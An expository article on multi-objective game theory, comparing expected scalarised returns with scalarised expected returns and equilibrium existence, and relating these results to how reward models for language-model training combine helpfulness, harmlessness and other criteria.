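# Utilities of expected returns in multi-objective games and the combination of criteria in reward models

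## Vector payoffs, utility functions and reward models

Multi-objective game theory studies situations in which several people act at once and each cares about more than one thing. For example, a commuter choosing between taxi and train wants to save both money and time, and the taxi fare depends on whether someone else shares the ride. Each player receives a list of numbers, one for each criterion, and a utility function turns that list into a single number that the player tries to maximize. Companies that train AI language models do something that looks similar when they score a model's answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and perhaps other qualities, then combine the scores into one signal that they train the model to increase.

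Game theorists have found that when a player's utility function is nonlinear, it matters a great deal whether the player averages payoffs before or after applying it. If combining reward scores is the same kind of operation, those findings should be relevant to how developers train models. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the single-agent version of these games, in which one learner receives a list of rewards, offers tools for aligning language models with several values or several groups of people. It is less obvious that findings about games with several players, each with their own strategy and utility function, also apply to training language models.

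### Games with more than one payoff

In a normal-form game, players simultaneously choose one action each from a finite list, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. In the multi-objective version, each payoff is a vector with one entry per criterion. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two commuters. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, while the train costs 5 and takes 30. Commuters who share a taxi split the fare, so each receives (−10, −10). A lone taxi passenger receives (−20, −10), and a train passenger receives (−5, −30) whatever the other commuter does. The entries are negative because the commuters want to keep both cost and time low.

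Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as taking a taxi on 30% of days and the train on the rest. With a pure strategy, the player always takes the same action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1951 that ordinary games, where payoffs are single numbers, always have at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

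Deciding whether someone "gains" requires a single number for each payoff vector, because one option can be better on one criterion and worse on another. The lone taxi is faster than the train, for example, but the train is cheaper. A utility function, written u, maps each vector to a number. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. A commuter who puts weight ½ on each criterion values the shared taxi at −10, the lone taxi at −15 and the train at −17.5. However, someone who must reach work by nine may get the full value from any journey that is fast enough and none from a slower one, which no weighted sum can represent.

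Once players randomise, the payoff vector r is itself random, and there are two ways to bring u to bear on it:

Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(r)]. Apply the utility function to each outcome, then average.

Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[r]). Average the vectors, then apply the utility function.

Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, illustrate the difference between ESR and SER with a commuter who wants a balance of speed and comfort, so that u = p₁ · p₂. The payoff is (0, 2) on one day and (2, 0) on the next. Under ESR, each day has a utility of 0 because one factor is zero, so the average utility is 0. SER applies the same utility function to the average payoff over the two days, (1, 1), which gives a utility of 1.

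The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Averaging first leaves out the covariance. For this commuter, speed and comfort are perfectly opposed, with a covariance of −1, which accounts for the one-unit gap between the two answers. If the commuter's good days were good on both criteria, ESR would be the higher of the two.

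SER and ESR suit different problems. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, give the rule of thumb that SER is right when people play a game many times and their utility depends on the average payoff, and ESR is right when the payoff of a single play matters. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a patient, who goes through a treatment once and has no use for the average patient's outcome, with a company that processes many videos every day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay.

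Even when a decision is repeated, the answer depends on whether a good outcome compensates for a bad one for the person whose utility it is. A commuter with a monthly travel budget can offset expensive days with cheap ones. Another commuter who makes the trip just as often but must be on time every day cannot make up for being late on Monday by being punctual on Tuesday.

The choice also changes what a player should do. In another example from Ropke and colleagues, an athlete shares a small gym with a resident who always takes the treadmill. The athlete can run, for a payoff of (4, 1) in cardiovascular health and strength, or lift weights, for (1, 4), and again multiplies the two to get utility. If the athlete calculates utility for each workout and then averages, running, lifting and any mixture of them are all worth 4. If the athlete averages the payoffs first, an even mixture gives (2.5,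 2.5), which is worth 6.25. An SER player can therefore have a reason to randomise other than being unpredictable to an opponent.

With a linear utility function, the two criteria give the same value. If u is a weighted sum with fixed weights, then E[w₁r₁ + w₂r₂] = w₁E[r₁] + w₂E[r₂]. Had the commuter added speed and comfort instead of multiplying them, each day would have been worth 2, and so would the average day (1, 1). Rădulescu and colleagues prove that, with linear utilities, the two criteria have the same equilibria in finite games. They also note that most earlier theory on multi-objective games assumed linear utilities, which is probably why so few authors said which criterion they meant. With nonlinear utilities, the criteria can differ so drastically that some games have no Nash equilibrium under SER.

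### From human comparisons to a training signal

A language model's policy is its probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust that policy to produce responses that people prefer. Raters usually pick the better of two responses to a prompt rather than scoring each one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many of these choices so that it can assign a numerical score to any response.

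The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training fits the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities.

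The method can also use judgements on separate criteria. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, observe that people find it hard to say which of two essays is better overall and easier to say which is clearer or more original. Developers can collect a separate set of comparisons for each criterion, and *MetaAligner* (2024) has a Bradley–Terry formula for each one. A response then receives a list of criterion scores, r(x, y) = (r₁(x, y), …, r_m(x, y)), the counterpart of a payoff vector. Some developers train a separate reward model for each criterion and combine the results with adjustable weights. Meta's Llama 2 Chat had two reward models. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) instead uses a single model with several outputs and adds them up.

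With one combined score r in hand, developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average runs over prompts from a training set and over responses that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The factor β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it move further to get high scores. (Some papers, including *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), write the weight as 1/β, so that a large β has the opposite effect.) If the policy can take any form, the best one has an explicit formula. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the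 probabilities add up to one. High-scoring responses become more common, but responses that were possible before remain possible, so the model still randomises even when one response has the top score.

### Three places for the utility function

The objective above uses a single score that already combines the criterion scores. If we replace that single score with the list of criterion scores, a utility function could combine them at any of three points.

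At the level of the response, the objective is E[u(r(x, y))]. Each response gets its own utility, and training maximises the average. In RLHF, one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, so this is ESR. Mertens and colleagues distinguish a further criterion for longer tasks, which applies u at every time step and sums the results. With only one step per episode, this criterion coincides with ESR, but the two differ if a developer treats a whole conversation as the episode.

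The prompt-level objective is E_x[u(E_y[r(x, y)])]. It averages each criterion's score over the responses the model might give to a prompt, applies u to those averages to get a single number, and then averages that number over prompts.

At the level of the whole policy, the objective is u(E[r(x, y)]), which is the scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion. The reward vector is averaged over all prompts and responses, and u is then applied to that average.

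An invented example shows the difference between them. Suppose, ignoring the KL penalty, that helpfulness and harmlessness are each scored from 0 to 2, that u multiplies the two scores, and that users send two prompts equally often, one about medication and one about history. The first policy responds to both prompts at random, giving a fully helpful but completely unsafe answer, which scores (2, 0), half the time and a useless refusal, which scores (0, 2), the other half. The second always gives the dangerous answer about medication and always refuses the history question. The third always gives a decent, slightly cautious answer, which scores (0.9, 0.9).

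| Policy | Utility per response | Utility per prompt | Utility of the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random on both prompts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous on medication, refuses history | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steady | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The steady policy ranks first only under the response-level objective, while the random policy ranks first under the prompt-level objective. Under the policy-level objective, the model that endangers everyone who asks about medication ties for first place, because its refusals to answer history questions balance its overall averages. If the objectives used a weighted sum instead of the product, each policy would get the same value in all three columns.

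Some widely used algorithms already maximise a version of the prompt-level objective. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that when answers are marked only right or wrong, several training methods maximise E_x[h(t)], where t is the model's chance of answering question x correctly and h is an increasing function that depends on the method. For REINFORCE, the basic method, h(t) is t. For a method that samples answers and trains only on the correct ones, h(t) is close to log t. For GRPO, which samples a group of answers and rescales each reward by the spread within the group, h(t) is close to arcsin √t.

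These functions weight progress differently. An extra percentage point on a question that the model gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much under the GRPO function, and fifty times as much under the logarithm, as an extra point on a question it gets right half the time. Designers usually justify the rescaling as a way to reduce noise, and nobody seems to have chosen these weightings for their own sake. Davis and Recht say they are not sure why the GRPO function would be a good one. They add that a flexible enough model reaches the same result whichever h it trains on, since it can learn to answer every question correctly. This argument applies only when there is a single criterion. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, no policy maximizes both, and the choice of function affects which policy training produces.

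Game theory also has a counterpart to the prompt level. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside device sends each player a signal recommending an action, and no player gains by ignoring it. Rădulescu and colleagues found that SER can be defined in two ways in this setting. A player can apply u to the average payoff given the signal received, or to the average payoff over all possible signals. If a prompt is treated as the signal, the first is the prompt-level objective for a single prompt and the second is the objective for the whole policy.

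It is easy to switch levels without saying so. Xiong and Singh introduce a nonlinear combination of criterion scores as a formula for each response, then optimise the same formula on the policy's average scores, though they do describe the second version as an alternative way to measure performance. The switch would make no difference for a weighted sum, but with their more general formula it can change which policy is best, as it does in the table.

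### What a comparison has to establish

Whether a result about games applies to a particular way of combining feedback depends on four questions, one of which is at what level the average is taken.

Another question is whose utility it is. A game's definition includes a utility function for each player. The 2019 survey by Rădulescu and colleagues describes friends who let software agents choose a holiday for the group. They all get the same beach, hotel and museums but value them differently. In a reward model, the developer may choose the weights or the formula, but the scores being combined come from raters who disagree. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry training settles these disagreements by ranking responses according to how often a random rater prefers each one to a randomly drawn alternative. This is a version of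 the Borda count, a voting rule.

Suppose six out of ten raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A, with all pairs compared equally often. A majority prefers A to B, but A wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two responses and B wins 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. The score for a single criterion may therefore already be a compromise among people before a utility function combines it with the scores for other criteria.

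Players in a game choose their policies separately, and in a Nash equilibrium each player's policy is a best response to the others. Ordinary RLHF has one optimiser, which picks the model's responses to every prompt. According to the survey, a game in which all players share both payoffs and utility reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker. Most reward-model training resembles that case. Under SER, a single optimiser with a continuous utility function and finitely many possible responses always has a best policy, even where two players with the same payoffs would have no equilibrium. Equilibrium questions arise only if a training method has several parties choosing against one another.

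Finally, money and minutes have a meaningful scale, because zero cost means the trip was free and 20 minutes is twice as long as 10. Bradley–Terry scores have a unit of a kind, since a lead of 1 always stands for the same odds that a rater prefers one response to another. But those odds reflect how reliably raters agree, and a lead of 1 in helpfulness need not matter as much to anyone as a lead of 1 in harmlessness. The scores also have no natural zero, which is a serious problem for any utility function that multiplies them.

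## A game in which two players value the same payoffs differently

The proof that some games have no Nash equilibrium under SER uses a small example, which Rădulescu and colleagues call the (Im)balancing act game. Two players each choose left, middle or right (L, M or R), and both receive the same payoff vector:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays M | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays L | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
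| Player 1 plays M | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Player 1 plays R | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

The table can describe a four-day trip that two friends plan without consulting each other, with each friend filling two of the days. L means two days at the beach, R means two days in museums, and M means one of each. The payoff vector counts beach days and museum days. The total is always four, so the friends can only affect how evenly the trip is split.

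The two players receive the same payoffs, x on the first criterion and y on the second, but prefer different splits between the criteria. For a given total x + y, player 1's utility, u₁ = x² + y², is highest when one criterion gets everything. Player 2's utility, u₂ = x · y, is highest when x and y are equal.

| Payoff vector | Worth to player 1 | Worth to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 16 | 0 |
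| (3, 1) or (1, 3) | 10 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |

For both players, more of either criterion is never worse, and both would prefer (5, 5) to (2, 2). They conflict because the total is fixed. Since x + y = 4 in every cell, u₁ = x² + y² = 16 − 2xy = 16 − 2u₂. So the game is one of pure conflict, even though the two players always receive identical payoffs.

Players' interests can seem more aligned than they are if one examines only the utility functions. *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games* (Mannion and Rădulescu, 2023) measured alignment by correlating players' utilities over a grid of payoff vectors, with each criterion running from 1 to 3. On that grid, u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of about 0.97, which suggests near-perfect agreement, but the correlation is −1 on the vectors that the (Im)balancing act can produce.

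### Why there is no equilibrium under SER

Suppose the friends travel together often, and each applies their utility function to the average trip. Let a be the average number of beach days that player 1 plans per trip, and b the average number that player 2 plans. By mixing their actions, each can reach any number from 0 to 2. The average payoff is (a + b, 4 − a − b). If d = a + b − 2 stands for the surplus of beach days over an even split, the utilities become

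u₁ = 8 + 2d² and u₂ = 4 − d².

Player 2 can bring d to zero for any a by planning 2 − a beach days on average. So d must be zero in any Nash equilibrium, and player 1 then gets a utility of 8. But player 1 can get at least 10 for any b. Always playing L makes d equal to b, and always playing R makes it b − 2. These two values are 2 apart, so at least one of them is 1 or more away from zero. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

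The players never stop switching actions. If both start with M, the payoff is (2, 2), and player 1 gains by switching to L, which gives (3, 1). Player 2 then switches to R, which restores (2, 2). Player 1 also switches to R, which gives (0, 4), so player 2 moves to L, and player 1 follows again.

Another way to see the problem is to ask who commits first. If player 1 has to announce a strategy, player 2 evens out the trip and player 1 gets 8. If player 2 has to announce one, the best choice is an even contribution, and player 1 gets 10. In an ordinary finite game of pure conflict, von Neumann's minimax theorem makes these two numbers equal once players can randomise, so it does not matter who goes first. Under SER, a gap remains. (The chase also needs two people who choose separately. One trained model serving both sets of preferences would only have to pick a compromise.)

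### The trade-off game under ESR

If the friends care about each trip rather than the average trip, they do have an equilibrium, as do the players of every other finite game under ESR. Rădulescu and colleagues prove this by reducing the game to an ordinary one. They apply each player's utility function to the vector in every cell and put the resulting number in its place. Game theorists call the result the trade-off game. Averaging its entries gives exactly E[u(r)], so Nash's theorem applies, however odd the utility functions are. Here is the trade-off game for the (Im)balancing act, with player 1's utility first:

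| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays M | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays L | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
| Player 1 plays M | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| Player 1 plays R | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

In the paper's equilibrium, player 2 always chooses M, while player 1 chooses L half the time and R half the time. Against M, player 1 gets 10 from L or R and 8 from M, so no strategy beats an even mix of L and R. Against that mix, player 2 gets 2 from L (the average of 0 and 4), 3 from M and 2 from R, so M is best. Because the players' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium is worth 10 to player 1 and 3 to player 2.

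Under SER these strategies are not an equilibrium. The average of (3, 1) and (1, 3) is (2, 2), which gives player 1 a utility of 8, and player 1 could get 10 by always playing L. Player 1 needs to randomize because player 2 will counter any bias that player 2 can predict. Randomizing doesn't lower player 1's utility under ESR, since each trip is still lopsided. But under SER the beach trips and the museum trips average out to the even split that player 1 dislikes.

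The two players can use different criteria. Ropke and colleagues define Nash equilibrium for "blended" games, in which some players care about each outcome and others about the average. Their example is the gym from the previous section, where the resident cares about each workout and the athlete about a balanced routine.

Testing both ways of mixing the criteria on the (Im)balancing act shows that there is no equilibrium when player 1 uses SER. If player 1 uses ESR and player 2 uses SER, the strategies above are an equilibrium, with utilities of 10 for player 1 and 4 for player 2. Player 1 gets the uneven payoffs it wants on every trip, while the long-run average is even, as player 2 wants. If the criteria are swapped, player 1 always does best with pure L or pure R. Player 2's only best reply then brings the payoffs back to (2, 2), which gives player 1 a reason to switch, so no equilibrium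 exists.

### Recommendations from an outside device

The two kinds of correlated equilibrium under SER from the previous section are called single-signal and multi-signal. In a single-signal equilibrium, players average payoffs given the recommendation they received, while in a multi-signal equilibrium they average over all recommendations. In both, each player hears only their own recommendation.

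Rădulescu and colleagues give a single-signal equilibrium for the (Im)balancing act. Their device always recommends M to player 2. It recommends L to player 1 with probability 0.75 and R with probability 0.25. After hearing L, player 1 expects (3, 1), which is worth 10. Switching to R would give (1, 3), also worth 10, and switching to M would give (2, 2), worth 8. After hearing R, player 1 expects (1, 3), and switching to L or M would again give values of 10 and 8. Player 2 does not know what player 1 heard and expects 0.75 · (3, 1) + 0.25 · (1, 3) = (2.5, 1.5), worth 3.75. Switching to R would give (1.5, 2.5), also worth 3.75, and switching to L would give (3.5, 0.5), worth 1.75.

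No player gains by switching to another single action, which is all the paper's definition requires. But player 2 could gain by tossing a coin between M and R, which gives (2, 2), worth 4 to them. Under SER, a mixture can be better than every action in it, so comparing single actions is not enough. The example is easy to repair by having the device recommend L and R to player 1 with equal probability. Player 2 then gets (2, 2) by obeying, their best possible payoff in this game, and player 1 still gets 10. Correlated equilibria can therefore exist where Nash equilibria do not, as the theorem states.

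The same paper's second example is the (Im)balancing act without M, with the four remaining cells equally likely. When told to play L, player 2 expects (3, 1), which is worth 3 to them, and can again get 4 by tossing a coin instead. No other probabilities help, because player 2 would follow the recommendations only if every outcome were (2, 2), and player 1 would not accept that.

The single-signal definition is meant for signals that last. The paper's example is an electricity price that stays fixed for an hour or more while households decide every ten minutes whether to run an appliance. The definition suits player 1, who hears L and then gets a long run of (3, 1). It suits player 2 less well, because if player 1's signal stays fixed, player 2's actual average payoff is (3, 1) or (1, 3), worth 3, and not the (2, 2) in the calculation. A player 2 who noticed the run of beach trips would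 start planning museum days, so the equilibrium lasts only as long as player 2 does not learn from the payoffs.

When the signals change every time, the players average their payoffs over all of them, and Rădulescu and colleagues show that no correlated equilibrium exists. Player 1 can get a utility of at least 10 by ignoring the signals, and player 2 can get 4 the same way, but no average payoff gives both players that much.

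### Utility functions that guarantee an equilibrium

Ropke and colleagues looked for a condition on the utility functions that would rule such games out. They found one in quasiconcavity. A function u is quasiconcave if, for any two payoff vectors v and w and any λ between 0 and 1,

u(λv + (1 − λ)w) ≥ min{u(v), u(w)}.

In words, a blend of two payoff vectors is never worse than the worse of the two. Weighted sums satisfy this condition, as do products of non-negative payoffs and functions that return the lowest payoff. Economists often assume it because it describes people who would rather have some of everything than a lot of one thing. In the (Im)balancing act, Player 2 has this preference but Player 1 does not, since Player 1 values (4, 0) and (0, 4) at 16 each and their even blend, (2, 2), at only 8.

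They prove that if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium under SER. When two strategies are equally good for such a player, any mixture of them is at least as good. The player's best responses therefore form a convex set, which allows the proof to use standard fixed-point theorems.

Player 1's best responses do have a gap. If player 2 leans slightly towards museums, player 1's best response is to plan only museums, and if player 2 leans slightly towards the beach, player 1's best response is to plan only beach days. This skips the even mix, which is the only strategy to which M would be player 2's best response.

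The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it requires continuity. The commuter who must arrive by nine has a utility function that is quasiconcave but discontinuous, so the theorem does not apply to games that include that commuter.

Quasiconvex utility functions do not guarantee an equilibrium. Under such a function, for example x² + y², a blend of two vectors is never better than the better of the two. Ropke and colleagues give a two-action game in which both players have this utility function, and each player's first action gives a return only in the first criterion and the second only in the second. When the actions match, player 1 gets a utility of 4 and player 2 gets 1, and when they differ, these are reversed. This is a version of matching pennies, a game whose only equilibrium requires both players to randomise. But a player with a strictly convex utility function, as here,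 never gains from mixing, and is indifferent to it only if the actions lead to the same average vector, which cannot happen in this game. So neither player will randomise, and since no pair of fixed actions is stable, the game has no equilibrium.

A game can have equilibria under both criteria but none in common. In another of the paper's games, two players with the same payoffs and the same utility function each get (1, 0) if both choose A, (0, 1) if they choose differently and (−10, 0) if both choose B. Their utility is 0.1 times the first payoff plus the product of the two payoffs, with negative payoffs counted as zero in the product. Under ESR, the only equilibrium is for both to choose A, which gives each a utility of 0.1. In one equilibrium under SER, one player always chooses A and the other chooses A 55% of the time. Their average payoffs are then (0.55, 0.45), which give each a utility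 of 0.3025. The players can also swap roles, so there are at least two equilibria under SER.

### Equilibria without randomising

Pure equilibria, in which no player randomises, carry over more reliably between the two criteria. Ropke and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium under SER is also an equilibrium under ESR. Without randomness there is only one outcome, so both criteria give it the same utility. If no player can gain under SER by switching to a mixture of actions, then no player can gain by switching to a single action, and the same holds for single actions under ESR. Under ESR, a player who cannot gain from any single action cannot gain from a mixture either.

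The converse fails, because under SER a mixture may be better than every action in it. Rădulescu and colleagues present another 3×3 game with the same utility functions u₁ and u₂ and list three pure equilibria under SER. All three are equilibria of the trade-off game, but only the one that pays (3, 2) is an equilibrium under SER. In one of the others, both players choose L and receive (4, 1), which is worth 4 to player 2. Neither of player 2's other actions is worth more than 2. But if player 2 chooses M, which would give (1, 2), one time in six and L otherwise, the average payoff is about (3.5, 1.17), worth 4.08. The remaining one, which pays (1, 3), fails for the same reason.

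If every player has a quasiconvex utility function, mixing strategies never helps, and the pure equilibria are the same under SER, under ESR, and in games that combine SER and ESR players. One can find them all by building the trade-off game and checking its cells, without knowing which players use SER. Additional criteria add work only when converting payoff vectors to utilities.

All of this assumes that a combination of actions always yields the same payoff vector. Ropke and colleagues point out that the results on pure equilibria would not hold if payoffs were random. In that case, SER and ESR utilities can differ even when no player randomises.

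Quasiconcavity guarantees that an SER game has an equilibrium, while quasiconvexity guarantees that its pure equilibria are those of the trade-off game. Weighted sums satisfy both conditions, which is one reason games with linear utilities present few difficulties.

### A whole strategy as one action

A sequel, *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023), links these results to continuous games, in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, as when two firms set prices. It shows that every SER game with continuous utility functions is equivalent to a continuous game with one number per player as the payoff. Each mixed strategy in the original game, such as "L 30% of the time and R 70%", becomes a single action in the new one, with u(E[r]) as its payoff. A mixed equilibrium of the original game therefore corresponds to a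 pure equilibrium of the new one.

In the new game for the (Im)balancing act, each player in effect names a number from 0 to 2. Player 1 wants the sum to be far from 2, and player 2 wants it to be exactly 2. No pair of numbers satisfies both, so the game has no pure equilibrium, as is often the case with continuous games.

Conversely, continuous games with convex action sets, meaning that anything between two available actions is also available, can be written as games with vector payoffs under SER. The payoff vector records which strategies the players chose, and the utility functions determine how much each player values that outcome. Games with vector payoffs under SER are therefore about as general as continuous games, so a simple theory is unlikely to cover all of them.

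Continuous games always have an equilibrium if players can randomise over their actions. In the original multi-objective game, this means randomising over mixed strategies, which the paper calls playing a hierarchical strategy. In ordinary games such a strategy adds nothing, because multiplying out the probabilities gives a plain mixed strategy. Under SER the two can differ. In the paper's example, a player with utility x² + y² can get (3, 1) from one action and (1, 3) from another. Committing to one at random gives a utility of 10 whichever is chosen, while mixing them equally from play to play gives an average payoff of (2, 2) and a utility of 8.

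With hierarchical strategies, every multi-objective game with continuous utility functions has an equilibrium. In the (Im)balancing act, player 1 can toss a coin once to decide whether to play L or R on every trip, while player 2 always plays M. Player 1 gets 10 either way. Player 2 faces an average of (3, 1) or (1, 3) without knowing which, and gets 3. If player 2 leaned towards one side by t, the utility would be 4 − (1 + t)² in one case and 4 − (1 − t)² in the other, which averages to 3 − t², so M is best. The players get 10 and 3, as they do under ESR.

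The commitment must bind player 1, because tossing the coin again before each trip would give an ordinary mixture worth 8. Röpke and colleagues suggest an auction in which bidders must give a fixed strategy to an automated system that then runs many rounds. The utility function applies to the average payoff within each commitment, and the expectation over possible commitments is taken only afterwards. The prompt-level objective, E_x[u(E_y[r])], has the same structure, with prompts in place of commitments.

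The 2023 paper also tested whether methods for multi-objective games can solve continuous ones. It used fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the other's past behaviour. In a game with a known equilibrium at (0.397, 0.630), the players came close after about 100 rounds. In a pricing game between two firms, they found both known equilibria, in which one firm charges about 2.17 and the other about 25.16. However, converting the pricing game required limiting prices to a fixed range. When the minimum price was raised from 1 to 4, both firms settled on 22.99, an equilibrium of the restricted game but not of the original.

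### Games with many steps

More recent work has extended these results to Markov games, in which players act repeatedly and their actions affect the situations they face later. In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024) let a player's utility depend on how often the player takes each action in each situation over the long run. A utility function applied to average rewards is a special case. They prove that if the utilities are continuous, and concave in the player's own long-run behaviour, there is an equilibrium in which each player keeps to a single policy. They use "mixed strategies" to mean distributions over whole policies, which correspond to hierarchical strategies.

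*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a simpler proof that also covers utilities that depend on everyone's long-run behaviour, such as a team's goal of patrolling an area evenly. It adds a learning algorithm that does not require the rules of the game in advance, with guarantees for games in which the players' interests are aligned. The paper still assumes concavity, which is stricter than quasiconcavity. This hardly matters for player 2 in the (Im)balancing act, because √(xy) is concave and ranks average payoffs in the same order as xy. But no order-preserving rescaling can make player 1's utility concave, because player 1 likes (2, 2) less than either of the two vectors it lies between.

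Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, confirm that an ESR equilibrium always exists in finite Markov games and that an SER equilibrium may not, even with continuous utilities that strictly increase in every criterion. (Their ESR applies the utility function at each step and adds up the results, rather than applying it to the total.) They also object that ESR can lead a player to choose an option with a lower average payoff on every criterion than another available strategy. Suppose a player can choose (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) or (1, 0), with utility √x + √y. Under ESR the player chooses the first option, which has a utility of about 1.26, while the other two each have a utility of 1. But a coin toss between the other two has an average payoff of (0.5, 0.5), which is higher on both criteria.

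Whether this counts against ESR depends on whose utility it is. A patient treated only once would get nothing on one criterion however the coin landed, so they have good reason to prefer the sure (0.4, 0.4). For a company that repeats the choice daily, the example is a reason to use SER.

Lin and colleagues recommend avoiding fixed utility functions altogether. In a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, no player can change only their own policy and improve on one criterion without losing on another. Such an equilibrium always exists. They prove that the Pareto–Nash equilibria of a finite Markov game are exactly the Nash equilibria that arise when each player uses some weighted sum with positive weights. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (2026) uses a similar correspondence for a weaker equilibrium, which rules out only switches that are strictly better on every criterion that matters to the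 player.

Players with linear utilities can have very different equilibria from players with nonlinear ones. Mannion and Rădulescu searched a grid of strategies in a 2×2 game with shared payoffs, where each player's utility was a weighted product of the two criteria. For some weights, every Nash equilibrium they found under SER was Pareto-dominated, meaning that another pair of strategies had a higher average payoff on one criterion and at least as high a payoff on the other. With weighted sums, at least one equilibrium was always undominated.

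In the (Im)balancing act, every pair of strategies is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, because beach days and museum days always add up to 4 and a gain in one is a loss in the other. The Pareto–Nash concept guarantees an equilibrium by leaving out the utility functions, which are the only way the two players differ.

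## Weighted-sum reward models

Games like the (Im)balancing act are difficult because at least one player has a nonlinear utility function. Most developers who train language models on several criteria use a linear one. They score each response on each criterion, multiply every score by a weight and add the results:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_m r_m(x, y).

Training then maximises the average of R minus the KL penalty. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the usual objective for RLHF with several reward models.

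*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses seven such scores to train models to write Python programs. The weights are 0.05 each for correct formatting, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution and 0.20 for speed. A correctly formatted program that runs but fails a test earns 0.40, plus up to 0.30 for resembling the reference solution. One that passes every test earns at least 1.00, so with these weights a wrong program cannot outscore a right one.

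### Where the weights come from

Hu and colleagues chose their weights themselves, which is common. In TRL, an open-source library for training language models, users set the weights in a line of a configuration file. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.5 for format.

Developers can also learn the weights from data. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) described an early example, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. This reward model learned from eight datasets to predict ratings on 19 criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small separate network takes the prompt and outputs a weight for each criterion. The weights are never negative and always add up to one. This design is meant to make safety count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous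 answer, and much less when someone wants help with a maths problem.

Wang and colleagues trained the small network to set these weights, rather than choosing them by hand. They used ten datasets of pairwise preferences and the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the weighted sum would predict which response the rater preferred overall. The weights therefore reflect the choices of the raters in those datasets, but the scores they multiply may reflect the judgements of different raters.

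Most of the 19 scores also rose with the length of the response. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others. This can give verbosity a negative weight in the final sum, even though the network cannot output one. The finished model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two responses. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6.

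Another option is to train one reward model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so that the data determine the balance between the two. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small models on one kind of comparison or on both. On an easy test of helpfulness, the helpfulness-only models chose correctly 87% of the time, the harmlessness-only models 18% and the mixed models 88%. On a test with deliberately misleading answers, the figures were 23%, 65% and 22%. On both tests, the mixed models performed almost as if they had been trained only on helpfulness comparisons. With separate scores and explicit weights, a developer could at least have seen that balance and changed it.

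### Why the mapping is exact

A developer with fixed weights is like a single player with a linear utility function. The responses are the player's actions, and the criterion scores are the payoff vector. Because the utility is linear, ESR and SER agree, so the developer gets the same result by applying the weights per response, per prompt or to the whole policy. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because the objective subtracts the same penalty in each case.

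The KL penalty makes the absolute size of the weights matter. Doubling every weight changes nothing in a game, but in training with the penalty it has the same effect as halving β, because the best policy depends only on the ratios w₁/β and w₂/β.

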